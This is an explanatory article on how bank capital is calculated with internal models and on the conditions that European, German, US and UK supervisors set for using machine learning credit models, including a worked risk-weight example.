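# What bank supervisors demanded before approving machine learning for regulatory capital

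## Bank capital, internal models and the supervisor's permission

Bank supervisors are public authorities that check whether banks could survive heavy losses. One of their main tools is regulatory capital, which consists of the loss-absorbing funds, mainly shareholders' money, that the law requires a bank to have in proportion to its risks. Many large banks calculate part of this requirement with their own statistical models, which estimate how likely borrowers are to default and how much the bank would then lose. Banks need a supervisor's permission to use these models, including any built with machine learning, which here means complex models such as random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. Supervisors rarely publish their decisions on individual models, so most of what outsiders know about their demands comes from rules, guides, experiments, replies to consultations and summaries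 of inspections.

### Why banks hold capital

Banks fund most of their lending with other people's money, through deposits and bonds. Without capital rules, they would use even less of their shareholders' money. Dzezulskis, Libertucci and McPhilemy (2026) write in *Understanding the EU banking sector's capital framework*, a European Central Bank (ECB) newsletter article, that the rules are meant to ensure that shareholders can absorb unexpected losses.

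The Basel Committee, a standing group of central banks and supervisors whose standards countries write into their own law, defines unexpected losses as those above the average a bank can forecast. Some borrowers default every year, and the bank covers the average cost, called the expected loss, through the interest it charges and the provisions it sets aside. In a bad year losses run far above the average, and no bank can charge enough interest to cover such peaks in full. According to the Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), capital exists to absorb that excess.

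The capital a bank must hold against a loan depends on the loan's risk. A bank multiplies each exposure by a percentage, the risk weight, and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. Its minimum capital is 8% of that sum, before any extra buffers. A €1 million loan therefore requires €80,000 of capital at a risk weight of 100% and €40,000 at 50%.

There are two ways to arrive at the risk weight. Under the standardised approach the rules themselves fix it. The corporate table in the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* runs from 20% for companies with the best credit ratings to 150% for those with the worst, and most companies without a rating get 100%. (Countries that do not allow credit ratings in their rules use a simpler scheme.) The bank's own opinion of the borrower can push the weight up but never down. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, the bank feeds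 its own estimates into a formula that the Committee has written. Three of the inputs describe the risk of the loan:

- Probability of default (PD) is the estimated chance that the borrower defaults within one year.
- Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the exposure that the bank would lose if that happened, after selling collateral and recovering what it can. Banks have to estimate it for a downturn, when collateral fetches less.
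- Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower would owe at that moment, including any part of a credit line that it would probably draw first.

The product of the three is the expected loss in euros. Every bank on the IRB approach estimates PD. For corporate loans, only banks with permission for the "advanced" version also estimate LGD; the others use a prescribed value.

### The formula, and one loan worked through it

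For corporate loans the formula gives K, the capital requirement as a share of the exposure. Written out in steps, it reads:

Stressed PD = N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) )

K = LGD × (Stressed PD − PD) × maturity factor

Risk-weighted assets = 12.5 × K × EAD

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a point on the bell curve into a probability, and G is its inverse. The formula uses a simple model in which a company defaults when the value of its assets falls below what it owes. G(PD) converts the bank's estimate into the threshold at which this happens in an average year. G(0.999) represents an economy so bad that losses should exceed the bank's capital only once in a thousand years. The Committee chose this strict level partly to protect against errors in the banks' own estimates. N then converts the shifted threshold back into a probability, which the Committee calls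 the conditional PD. Subtracting the ordinary PD removes the expected loss, which the bank should already have covered.

R, the asset correlation, measures how closely the borrower's fortunes follow the economy. The Committee sets it, not the bank:

R = 0.12 × (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) + 0.24 × e^(−50 × PD)

(The original divides two terms by a number so close to one that it makes no difference.) R runs from 24% for the safest companies down to 12% for the riskiest, on the reasoning that weak firms tend to fail for reasons of their own. Smaller firms get a lower R. The last part allows for M, the remaining life of the loan in years, because a longer loan has more time to deteriorate:

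Maturity factor = (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

At one year the factor is exactly 1. The multiplier of 12.5, the reciprocal of 8%, converts a capital requirement into risk-weighted assets.

Suppose a bank has a fully drawn loan of €1 million to a large company, with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years. The bank's model estimates the PD at 1%. A new model estimates it at 0.5%, and nothing else changes.

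| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Asset correlation R | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Stressed PD | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in the stressed year (LGD × stressed PD) | 6.31% | 4.40% |
| Expected loss (LGD × PD) | 0.45% | 0.23% |
| Maturity factor | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital requirement K | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Risk weight (12.5 × K) | 92.3% | 69.6% |
| Capital for the loan | €73,900 | €55,700 |

Both results agree with the illustrative table the Basel Committee published in 2004, which gives 92.32% and 69.61%. The newer table in the Committee's *Application guidance* gives 82.06% and 61.88%. These figures are lower only because the newer table uses an LGD of 40%, now the prescribed value for ordinary unsecured corporate loans. K is proportional to LGD, so multiplying the newer figures by 45/40 gives the older ones.

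Halving the PD reduces the capital the bank needs for this loan by about €18,200, or a quarter. On a portfolio of €10 billion in identical loans, the reduction would be about €182 million. Residential mortgages have a similar formula, with a fixed correlation and no maturity factor, and the effect there is stronger. At an LGD of 45%, the same change in PD lowers the risk weight from 56.40% to 35.08%. The standardised approach doesn't use the bank's PD estimate, so the bank would save no capital under it.

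This is the basic reason for the supervisor's interest in the model. The Committee acknowledged in its 2005 note that banks have an incentive to minimise capital, because holding less frees resources for profitable investment. A bank therefore gains whenever its model rates its borrowers as safer, and the formula produces the same saving whether or not the rating is correct. If the true PD of the company above is still 1%, the bank holds €18,200 too little capital and has also halved its allowance for expected loss.

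Some limits apply whichever model a bank uses. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* chapter on risk components sets a minimum probability of default (PD) of 0.05% for loans to companies and banks, and the output floor restricts how far internal models can lower a bank's total capital requirement. Within those limits, whether a bank holds enough capital still depends a good deal on the accuracy of its estimates.

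### Ranking borrowers, then attaching a probability

A bank usually takes two steps rather than putting an individual PD for each company straight into the formula, and the difference between those steps matters for machine learning.

In risk differentiation, the model ranks borrowers and sorts them into grades. The chapter on minimum requirements in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* requires at least seven grades for companies that have not defaulted and one for those that have. In risk quantification, the bank assigns a PD to each grade. For corporate loans, this PD must be a long-run average of the yearly default rates in that grade. If an average of 1% of the companies in grade 4 defaulted each year over the observation period, every company now in grade 4 gets a PD of 1%, perhaps with a margin for uncertainty.

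Machine learning is mainly a tool for ranking borrowers by risk. It does this well when there are many inputs, but it can add little to the calculation of a long-run average. In its *Discussion Paper on Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2021), the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts technical rules for banks, included risk differentiation among the existing uses but not risk quantification. Its example is a supporting module that uses text about a company to raise or lower the grade that a traditional model assigned. The other uses are less directly tied to the capital figure: preparing data, selecting variables, and building challenger models, which banks use to test the model in force and not to set capital.

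A model that only ranks borrowers can still have a large effect on required capital, even though historical default rates anchor the PDs. Suppose a bank has two loans like the one above, both in a grade with a PD of 1%, and a sharper model moves one to a grade at 0.5% and the other to a grade at 1.5%. The average PD is unchanged, but under the Committee's 2004 table the risk weights become 69.61% and 105.59%. Their average falls from 92.32% to 87.60%, and the capital required for the pair falls by about €7,500. This happens because the risk weight rises more slowly as PD increases, so the requirement falls more for the safer borrower than it rises for the riskier one.

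If the new ranking is real, the formula is meant to produce the saving. But the ranking may partly reflect chance patterns in the data used to build the model, which is called overfitting. The ECB's guide to internal models (2026) describes how overfitting can distort the PDs. Banks commonly use the same data to train the ranking model and to measure default rates in the resulting grades. A machine learning model may separate defaulters from survivors better in that data than it will among new borrowers. The measured PDs can then be too low in the safe grades and too high in the risky ones. This false spread in PDs would lower capital in the same way as the spread in the example.

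### Who grants permission, and who checks the model first

In the euro area, the ECB decides on applications from the large banks that it supervises directly, and national authorities decide on those from smaller banks. Elsewhere, national authorities such as the Prudential Regulation Authority in the United Kingdom make the decision. EU law requires the ECB to grant permission if a bank meets the legal requirements, so the ECB cannot refuse a model just because it dislikes the technique. The decision on a complex model therefore depends largely on how supervisors interpret those requirements.

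Under the Basel standard, a bank must satisfy its supervisor that the model predicts well and that its use will not distort the capital requirement. The bank must also have used a broadly compliant rating system for at least three years before it qualifies. The ratings must play an essential role in its lending decisions and risk management, so a system built only to calculate capital does not qualify. Requiring banks to use the ratings in lending counters the incentive to underestimate risk, since a bank that lent on the basis of PDs that were too low would misjudge its borrowers. After approval, the bank has to keep meeting the requirements and obtain new approval for certain changes to the model. If it falls short, the supervisor may ask for additional capital or reconsider whether the bank can use the IRB approach.

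Before a model reaches the supervisor, several groups inside the bank have worked on it:

- The development function designs and builds it. The Basel standard places responsibility for rating systems with a credit risk control unit, which must be independent of the staff who make the loans and which also takes part in validation.
- The validation function tests it before first use and then every year. The ECB expects large and complex banks to put developers and validators in separate units under different senior managers. Small banks may keep them in one unit, provided that they are different people.
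- Internal audit reviews the whole arrangement, including the validators' work, and reports directly to the bank's top management body.

The board, or one of its committees, and senior management approve all material aspects of the rating process. The Basel standard expects them to have a general understanding of the system, and senior managers to have a good understanding of its design and operation. This is harder to meet for a model with thousands of parameters than for the models banks had in mind when the Basel Committee drafted the rules.

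### What supervisors count as machine learning

In its broad sense, machine learning covers any model whose parameters a computer estimates from data, including linear regression. The EBA acknowledged this in its 2021 paper but narrowed the term to fit the way bankers use it. In its working definition, machine learning models have many parameters, need large volumes of data, possibly including unstructured data such as text, and can reflect non-linear relations between variables. Regression and simple decision trees count as traditional models under this definition.

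The ECB's definition is similar. It also refers to many parameters, non-linear functions and the need for large amounts of data, but it adds that the techniques are "highly complex and presenting limited explainability/interpretability". It expressly excludes generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. Neither authority sets a precise boundary between machine learning and other techniques. The EBA points out that even a linear regression becomes steadily harder to follow as the modeller adds squared and higher terms. Because the ECB includes limited explainability in its definition, it is not obvious how it would classify a flexible model that people can still read directly.

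Logistic regression scores a borrower by giving every input a fixed weight, adding up the weighted inputs and a constant, and converting the total into a probability of default between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve. In an invented example, the constant is −6, the weight on a company's ratio of debt to assets is 3, and a late payment in the past year adds 0.9. A company with a ratio of 0.6 and no late payment scores −4.2, which corresponds to a probability of default of about 1.5%. With a late payment it scores −3.3, or about 3.6%. The late payment adds the same 0.9 to every company's score, and a validator or board member can look at that figure and ask whether it makes sense.

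A boosted-tree model is made up of decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions (is the debt ratio above 0.5? was there a late payment?) that leads to a small number to add to the score or subtract from it. The computer builds the trees one after another, often for several hundred rounds, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. To score a company, it runs the company through every tree, adds up the numbers and converts the total into a probability with the same S-shaped curve. So a late payment may count heavily for an indebted builder and hardly at all for a supermarket with plenty of cash. That flexibility can make the ranking more accurate, but it also means the model has no single weight for a late payment that anyone could look up.

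## The European authorities' view: allowed if explained, justified and controlled

EU law does not stop a bank from calculating its capital with a model that has no readable weights. The Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR), which turns the Basel standard into EU law, sets conditions that apply to every internal model, whatever the technique. The EBA and the ECB therefore consider machine learning permissible if the bank understands the model, gains enough performance from it to justify the complexity, and keeps it under control.

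The demand that models be understandable comes from general conditions in the CRR. Risk estimates must be "plausible and intuitive". A bank must document the theory and assumptions behind a statistical model, and its staff must complement the model's results with their own judgement. Outsiders must be able to follow how the bank assigned a borrower to a grade. In its 2021 discussion paper, the EBA argued that complex models make these conditions harder to meet, but that this does not necessarily rule the models out. For example, it may be difficult to find a clear economic link between inputs and outputs, but a bank can look for tools that help to interpret the model. The EBA also pointed out that the CRR requires a model to separate good borrowers from bad ones, and that machine learning might do this better.

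### Three documents, none of them binding

The EBA published the discussion paper in November 2021, when banks were avoiding machine learning in capital models. Some banks had told the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, that supervisors did not understand the techniques and that banks could not predict whether a model would be approved. The EBA asked the industry 17 questions and proposed recommendations. It set out principles instead of listing which models would be acceptable for which purpose. The paper carries a disclaimer that its views are preliminary and do not bind the EBA.

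The EBA's follow-up report, *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (August 2023), summarised 14 responses, eight of them from associations, and advised readers to treat the conclusions with caution because banks had so little experience to report. The EBA kept its recommendations largely as they were, but refined the one on model changes and added an analysis of data protection law and the planned AI Act. It also softened the wording, for example by changing "institutions should avoid" unnecessary complexity to "institutions are recommended to avoid" it.

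The ECB approves models and the EBA does not, so the ECB's guide to internal models matters more to a large euro-area bank applying for approval. The guide dates from 2017, but the ECB first included a section on machine learning in the July 2025 version. In its announcement, the ECB (2025) explained that the industry had asked for clarification. The aim was to ensure that such models are adequately explainable and that their performance justifies their complexity. The section has 49 numbered paragraphs and is far more detailed than the EBA's recommendations. It remains in the June 2026 version, from which the ECB removed only the material on estimating how much of a credit line a borrower will draw.

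The guide does not bind banks either. When reissuing it, the ECB (2026) stressed that its supervisory publications create no new legal obligations. The binding rules are the CRR and the European Commission's more detailed regulations under it, and the guide explains how the ECB interprets them. Where the ECB calls something "best practice", a bank may comply in another way. The guide still matters in practice because the ECB's teams use it to assess applications. A bank that departs from it has to persuade those teams that it meets the law by other means.

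### The main demands

In the order of the ECB's guide, a bank that wants to use machine learning in a capital model should meet these demands:

- **Skills:** everyone who builds, checks, uses or approves the model knows enough about machine learning for their role.
- **Model changes:** the bank defines which updates count as changes to the approved model, and generally seeks permission for the initial switch to machine learning.
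- **Validation:** independent staff challenge the design and test the model on data it has not seen.
- **Internal audit:** auditors examine the most complex models more often and in more depth.
- **Data:** the bank checks that its data suit the technique and looks for sources of bias.
- **IT and outsourcing:** systems keep a record of how the model works, and the bank stays in charge of anything a supplier does.
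- **Documentation:** an outsider could rebuild the model.
- **Complexity:** the gain in performance justifies it.
- **Explanation:** the bank can show what drives the model overall and in a single case.
- **Use:** the model also serves the bank's real decisions.
- **Overrides:** staff can correct the model for good reasons, and the bank studies how often they do so.

The ECB applies these demands in proportion to the model's complexity and machine learning's role in it. It demands less of a module that reads company reports and slightly adjusts a traditional rating than of a neural network that produces the whole rating. The ECB also expects banks to consider machine learning when deciding which models are "material", a label that brings closer reporting to management and more validation.

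The machine learning section sets few numerical limits. For example, it doesn't specify how much better a complex model must perform or how many overrides are too many. It also doesn't describe any model that the ECB approved or refused.

### Knowledge, from the developers to the board

The ECB lists the people who need to know about machine learning: developers, validators, auditors, the staff who use the ratings, senior managers, board members and the board's risk committee. A subsidiary with its own capital requirement must have enough knowledge in-house too.

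The EBA recommends a simple summary of the variables that drive the model and their main relationships with its predictions, to help board members and senior managers reach the understanding the law expects. The ECB wants evidence of how the bank builds this understanding, for instance through workshops or training, and does not accept routine reports alone. It considers it best practice for board or committee minutes to show members debating and challenging the models.

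This gives an inspector only indirect evidence to check. Minutes can prove that a director asked a question about the model, but they are weaker evidence that the director understood the answer. Neither authority proposes a test of understanding.

### Data: more checks and some reluctance about text

Besides its usual quality controls, a bank should explore the data for a machine learning model to understand the formats, how missing values are treated and possible sources of bias. The ECB also considers it best practice to have standards, in line with common practice or published research, for judging whether the type, amount and source of the data suit the technique. It mentions synthetic data, which a computer generates, and unstructured data such as documents, social media interactions and video.

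The EBA is more reserved about unstructured data. It recommends that banks avoid them if conventional data predict about as well. The CRR requires at least five years of history for estimating a PD, and a new source of data may not go back that far. Sensitive personal details are also harder to find in free text than in a table. The EBA noted in 2023 that the EU's new consumer credit directive, then close to adoption, would bar lenders from using data from social networks, or on matters such as health and ethnic origin, to assess whether a consumer can repay. A bank would have trouble using a model trained on such data for consumer loans.

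The borrowers in data from outside the bank may differ from the bank's own. The EBA recommends measuring whether this reduces the model's performance on the bank's customers. It also warns against feeding one machine learning model's score into another without extra care, since this can create a feedback loop.

### A model that an outsider can rebuild

The ECB expects every internal model to have documentation from which a qualified third party could understand the method and repeat the development. Repeating it is fairly simple for a logistic regression, since the same data and fitting method produce the same weights. But many machine learning methods involve chance. A random forest trains each of its decision trees on a different random draw of borrowers, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. A company near the boundary between two grades could receive a different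 grade in each run.

Computers generate these random draws from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same draws. The ECB therefore expects banks to store the seeds, along with the model's parameters and its hyperparameters, which are settings that shape the training, such as the number of branches in a tree. In some cases, banks should also store the exact order of the observations. Some methods learn from small batches of data in turn, so training on the same companies in a different order can produce a different model.

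With these records, an inspector can rebuild the model and compare it with the one in use. If the two differ, the bank can no longer attribute the difference to randomness in training and has to look for another cause, such as an error or an undocumented change. The ECB also asks for explanations, because a bank could reproduce a neural network exactly and still be unable to explain a single rating.

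As best practice, the ECB also recommends IT systems that track each version of the model and the steps and choices behind it, so that the bank can reproduce and verify the model's decisions. In 2021, the EBA pointed out that a complicated specification makes it harder to check whether the IT system runs the model as its developers intended.

### Suppliers and auditors

A bank may pay another company to develop its model, but it remains responsible for the result. The contract should give supervisors full and timely access to everything they need, including the details of the model's development, and should oblige the supplier to help answer supervisors' questions. The bank needs enough information to validate the model on its own portfolio and enough expertise to take over the work in an emergency. It should also have a plan in case the supplier stops maintaining the model properly. A supplier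 that developed the model should not validate it for the same bank until a prudent interval has passed.

None of this is specific to machine learning. The ECB adds only that a bank's outsourcing policy should cover machine learning models explicitly. But under the general terms, a bank could hardly use a supplier's model for capital if the supplier regarded it as a trade secret and refused to disclose how it had built it.

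Internal auditors assess the risks in each area of the rating systems and plan their reviews accordingly. Areas without signs of increased risk still get a thorough review, which the ECB calls a deep dive, at least every three years. The ECB expects banks typically to assume increased risk for machine learning models that are highly complex or update themselves, and to include a deep dive on them in the annual audit plan. It recommends additional audits if new shortcomings or unexpected events emerge during the year.

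### The use test

Under a rule that supervisors call the use test, a bank's ratings must also guide its lending and risk management. In the ECB's reading, a rating has to be in place before the bank grants or reviews a loan. Lending policies should refer to the ratings, for example when they set limits on lending to a borrower. The staff who monitor loans should learn promptly when a rating changes. The bank should also consider using the ratings to set prices, spot early signs of trouble, collect debts, calculate provisions and decide who may approve a loan, and it has to justify leaving them out of any of these areas.

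A bank may use somewhat different figures for capital and for other purposes, but it must document and justify the differences. For example, before it sets a price, it may remove the deliberate caution in its capital estimates, such as the downturn assumption in LGD.

The ECB wants a bank's internal policies to define a machine learning model's purpose, function and limits. If the bank leaves part of the model out of its lending decisions, it has to explain why. It also has to watch for new risks when it adapts the model for lending, for example by updating it more often or adding data on customers' online behaviour. If the bank uses the model to assess its capital needs under stress, the results should be explainable, plausible and not too optimistic.

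Loan officers therefore have to work with a complex model's ratings, and the ECB expects them to know the model's strengths and weaknesses. But the EBA recognised in 2021 that the rule may also discourage innovation. Because a model's use in lending is linked to its use for capital, a bank may hold back from using machine learning in lending if it doubts that the model could meet the strict conditions for capital.

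### Why frequent overrides count against the model

An override is a staff member's decision to change an input to the model or the rating it produces. Suppose a company has just lost its largest customer, but its latest accounts do not yet reflect this. The model still gives the company a good grade, so the credit analyst lowers it. The CRR requires this kind of human judgement, especially to take account of information that the model lacks.

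Overrides can also be abused, since an analyst who wants a loan approved could raise the grade. The ECB therefore expects the bank to list the acceptable reasons for overrides and to set limits on them, including on how many grades an analyst may move a borrower and what share of borrowers the bank may re-rate. The limits should be tighter for upgrades than for downgrades. The CRR also requires the bank to document each override and analyse how those borrowers perform afterwards.

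Before overriding a machine learning model's rating, an analyst has to understand why the model gave it, or they may correct for something the rating already reflects. The ECB expects staff to consult explanation tools first, and advises banks to record which tools they used for each override. If the model has very many inputs, the record should describe the information the model missed and why it matters for the borrower.

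Overrides should be exceptions, so a large number suggests a problem. If analysts keep downgrading construction companies for the same reason, the model probably lacks a relevant variable. The ECB treats excessive overrides, or a build-up of poorly justified ones, as a strong indicator against a machine learning model's design and assumptions, and especially against its complexity.

The number of overrides does not prove whether a model is good or bad, since analysts may override it wrongly or defer to a model they cannot follow. The ECB also asks banks to compare the ratings before and after overrides, which provides more useful evidence. If the corrected ratings predict defaults better, the model is missing something. If they do not, the bank should tighten its rules on overrides.

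### The link to the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's 2021 proposal put systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness in this class, because they can cut people off from credit, housing and other essentials. The EBA responded in 2023 that, of these systems, only those used to decide whether to grant a loan should count as high-risk, and that the Act should not apply directly to capital models. It asked lawmakers to make this clear.

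The EBA nevertheless expected that the Act could have a substantial indirect effect through the use test. If the model that sets capital must also inform lending decisions, requirements for the lending model can carry over to the capital model. The EBA compared the Act's draft requirements with the banking rules and found that most overlapped. Some of the rest were administrative or procedural, such as keeping technical documents for ten years. The EBA was worried about those that could change a model's behaviour, such as testing for bias and human oversight to protect fundamental rights.

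In the EBA's view, a sound model that treats customers differently because their credit risk differs does not in itself violate anyone's fundamental rights. It admitted that others might read the law differently, and that the capital rules are not designed to prevent unlawful discrimination. If a bank found that postcodes in its lending model stood in for ethnic origin and removed them, it would also have to remove them from the capital model or explain to its supervisor why the two models differ.

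The final Act, adopted in 2024, largely confirms the EBA's view. It keeps the assessment of individuals' creditworthiness in the high-risk class, with an exception for fraud detection. According to Recital 58, part of the explanatory text before the articles, systems provided for by EU law to calculate banks' capital requirements should not count as high-risk. Models that rate only companies fall outside the creditworthiness entry, which covers only individuals.

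In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, the amendments leave the Act's overall structure unchanged and keep credit among the high-risk uses. The main effect for banks is a delay in the duties for this group of high-risk systems, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

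The amendments do not settle what happens when one model serves both purposes. The European Commission addressed this in draft guidelines in May 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the draft treats systems that calculate capital for loans to individuals as typically outside the high-risk class, if the bank does not also intend to use them to assess those people's creditworthiness. This condition is hard to meet for many consumer-loan models, because the use test requires banks to use the ratings when approving credit. Even if a bank ran a separate scoring system for lending, the capital model's ratings would still have to play an essential role in the decision.

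Even in their final form, the guidelines will not settle what the Act means. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* notes that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In a footnote to its guide, the ECB writes only that the Act "could potentially affect" capital models through the use test.

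## The view that general rules for models are enough

Supervisors in Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada have seen no need for a separate rulebook on machine learning. They think the general rules for models already cover its risks, provided that banks and supervisors examine riskier models more closely. They call such rules technology-neutral because they apply whichever technique a bank uses.

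Only the German paper deals directly with permission to use a model for capital. The other three countries' documents are about model risk management, a bank's system for listing, testing, approving and monitoring its models. That system covers every kind of model, including those for pricing loans and detecting fraud. A bank can follow the guidance fully and still not have permission to calculate capital with its own model.

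### Germany: a list of characteristics instead of a definition

BaFin, the German financial supervisor, and the Bundesbank, the central bank, set out their position in the consultation paper *Machine learning in risk models* (July 2021), published four months before the EBA's. German supervisors do not generally approve algorithms, but capital models are an exception.

The two authorities declined to define machine learning, arguing that the approaches vary too much and that no clear line separates them from traditional techniques. In an annex, they collected definitions from textbooks, regulators and technology companies to show how hard it is to find a precise one. They noted that some established models share the features people associate with machine learning. Specifying the internal models of some insurance groups, for example, takes about as much computing power as training a neural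 network.

BaFin and the Bundesbank therefore proposed assessing how strongly a model shows each characteristic on a list. The results determine how closely supervisors inspect the model.

| Characteristic | What supervisors look at | When scrutiny increases |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the model space | The range of relationships the method could find between inputs and output | The range is wide and the result is hard to describe |
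| Training | The amount of calculation, and whether a second run could give a different model | Training is complex or partly random |
| Adaptivity | How often the model adjusts to new data | Adjustments are frequent or nearly continuous |
| Data | Sources, types and volume | There are many sources, or the data include text or synthetic records |
| Importance in the model | Whether the technique prepares data, supplies one module or produces the main result | The technique is central |
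| Area of application | What the bank does with the result | The result strongly affects the bank's risks |
| Automation | How far people control the process | The process runs largely by itself |
| Outsourcing and IT | Who builds and hosts the system | No change, because existing rules already cover this |

The first row concerns the set of relationships a model could find, which the authorities call the hypothesis space. A logistic regression with three inputs has only a constant and three weights to fit, so it can find only relationships of one simple kind. A deep neural network can fit a vast number of shapes, and the resulting one usually can't be described in a short formula.

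The first four characteristics describe how complex a model is, and so how likely it is to have errors that are hard to notice. The next three describe how much the bank relies on it. The authorities illustrated the approach with two invented rating systems. One is a logistic regression that estimates PD from a few structured variables. The other uses a neural network with many layers and variables, some of them unstructured. The network would attract more attention because of its complexity and its data. But the bank rarely retrains it and combines it with conventional models to estimate PD, so its adaptivity and importance are less of a concern than they could be. The paper sets no scores or weights for combining the characteristics, so the inspectors make the overall judgement.

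BaFin and the Bundesbank declined to write special rules for machine learning, but they still asked a lot of banks. They accepted that better performance can mean less transparency, but expected the modellers to show that the gain justified the loss. They cared more about whether the bank could explain the model's behaviour and show that it was plausible than about whether people could follow each calculation. They also wanted extra work on data quality, validation methods suited to the model's structure, and continuous rather than annual checks. They did not press banks to adopt machine learning, because the impetus had to come from the industry.

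In February 2022 BaFin and the Bundesbank summarised the replies in a second paper, also called *Machine learning in risk models*. Most respondents agreed that supervisors should not prescribe a definition and that the existing framework was sufficient. One objected that inspectors required "a degree of transparency and measurability that does not appear to be available". Opinions differed most on explainability and on when retraining counts as a change that needs approval. The two authorities concluded that both issues needed further discussion, and that any clearer expectations should be added to the existing frameworks in technology-neutral form.

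The agreement on the framework is not strong evidence that it works. According to the same paper, firms had hardly used machine learning in capital models, so few respondents can have tested the rules in a real application.

### The United States: effective challenge

The American approach goes back to April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and techniques to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A neural network that estimates PDs meets this definition just as a regression does.

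The central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. Suppose a bank is about to adopt a boosted-tree model whose advantage over the old model disappears on recent data. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch has little incentive to look for this problem. One who has only worked with regressions may not know which test would reveal it. A validator who finds it has little influence if the head of lending can ignore the report.

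The Federal Reserve and the OCC saw a model's users as a helpful but unreliable source of challenge, since users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. If a capital model's PDs are too high, the lending business will complain about the extra capital, but it has no such reason to complain about PDs that are too low.

Following SR 11-7 did not give a bank permission to use a model for capital. In a footnote, the agencies pointed out that the capital rules for banks with internal models had their own explicit validation requirements, which those banks also had to meet.

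### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. Randall Guynn, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, attributed the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, and to advances in modelling (*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

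Under SR 26-2, a bank fits its controls to the risk of each model. It considers the model's inherent risk, which rises with complexity and the number of assumptions, and its materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and how much business it affects. If a model is immaterial, the bank may do little more than list it and watch whether its use grows. The agencies generally regard models that serve regulatory requirements as riskier than others. A machine learning model for capital would rank among the riskiest because of both its purpose and its complexity.

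Effective challenge remains part of the guidance, but other changes make it easier to apply the guidance to machine learning. In 2011 the agencies wanted published research and sound industry practice to generally support a model's theory and logic. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now accept that, for some models, using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others may be more practical than evaluating its theory. This suits a boosted-tree model, whose several hundred trees have no economic theory behind them. The agencies also judge validation by its rigour rather than by where the validators sit in the organisation. If the business need is urgent, a bank may use a model before validation is complete, with closer monitoring or limits on its use.

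The legal weight of the guidance has also changed. In 2011 the agencies wrote that all banks should make sure their policies were consistent with its principles. SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and departing from it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says instead that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. A footnote in SR 26-2 similarly allows supervisors to act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner who finds that nobody independent has tested an important model can therefore still object, but has to show why this endangers the bank or breaks a rule.

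Opinions differ on whether this leaves examiners with enough power. Patrick Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that they already have some tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. But Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks, because the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks.

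SR 26-2 covers machine learning models other than generative and agentic AI. In November, the OCC (2026) confirmed this in a framework for its examiners and told them not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

### The United Kingdom: one set of principles for every technique

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its principles in *SS1/23* (2023). They took effect on 17 May 2024 and apply to models that inform business decisions, "regardless of technology". Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA publishes policy statement PS6/23* (2023) lists their five themes: identifying models and classifying their risk, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the remaining risk.

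Before settling on this text, the PRA asked whether the principles were insufficient for AI or machine learning in any respect. The PRA's *PS6/23* (2023) reports that 11 of the 26 respondents answered the question. They broadly agreed that the principles were sufficient, but said that explainability, frequent recalibration and monitoring would need more care. The PRA did not add a separate principle for AI or machine learning.

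Machine learning still affected the text in several places. The PRA defined a model more broadly than the American agencies had, so that systems with qualitative output, such as product recommendations, would count. When a bank sorts its models by risk, it must include at least one measure of complexity, though it may choose which. The draft also had a clause on models that recalibrate themselves. The PRA merged it into the general clause on model changes, reasoning that in both cases many small adjustments can add up to a large one that nobody has tested.

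The principles in SS1/23 apply only to banks that already have permission to use internal models for capital. A bank has 12 months to comply after it first gets permission, so compliance is not a condition of getting it. But the PRA expects to keep considering how well a bank develops, validates and controls its capital models when it reviews them.

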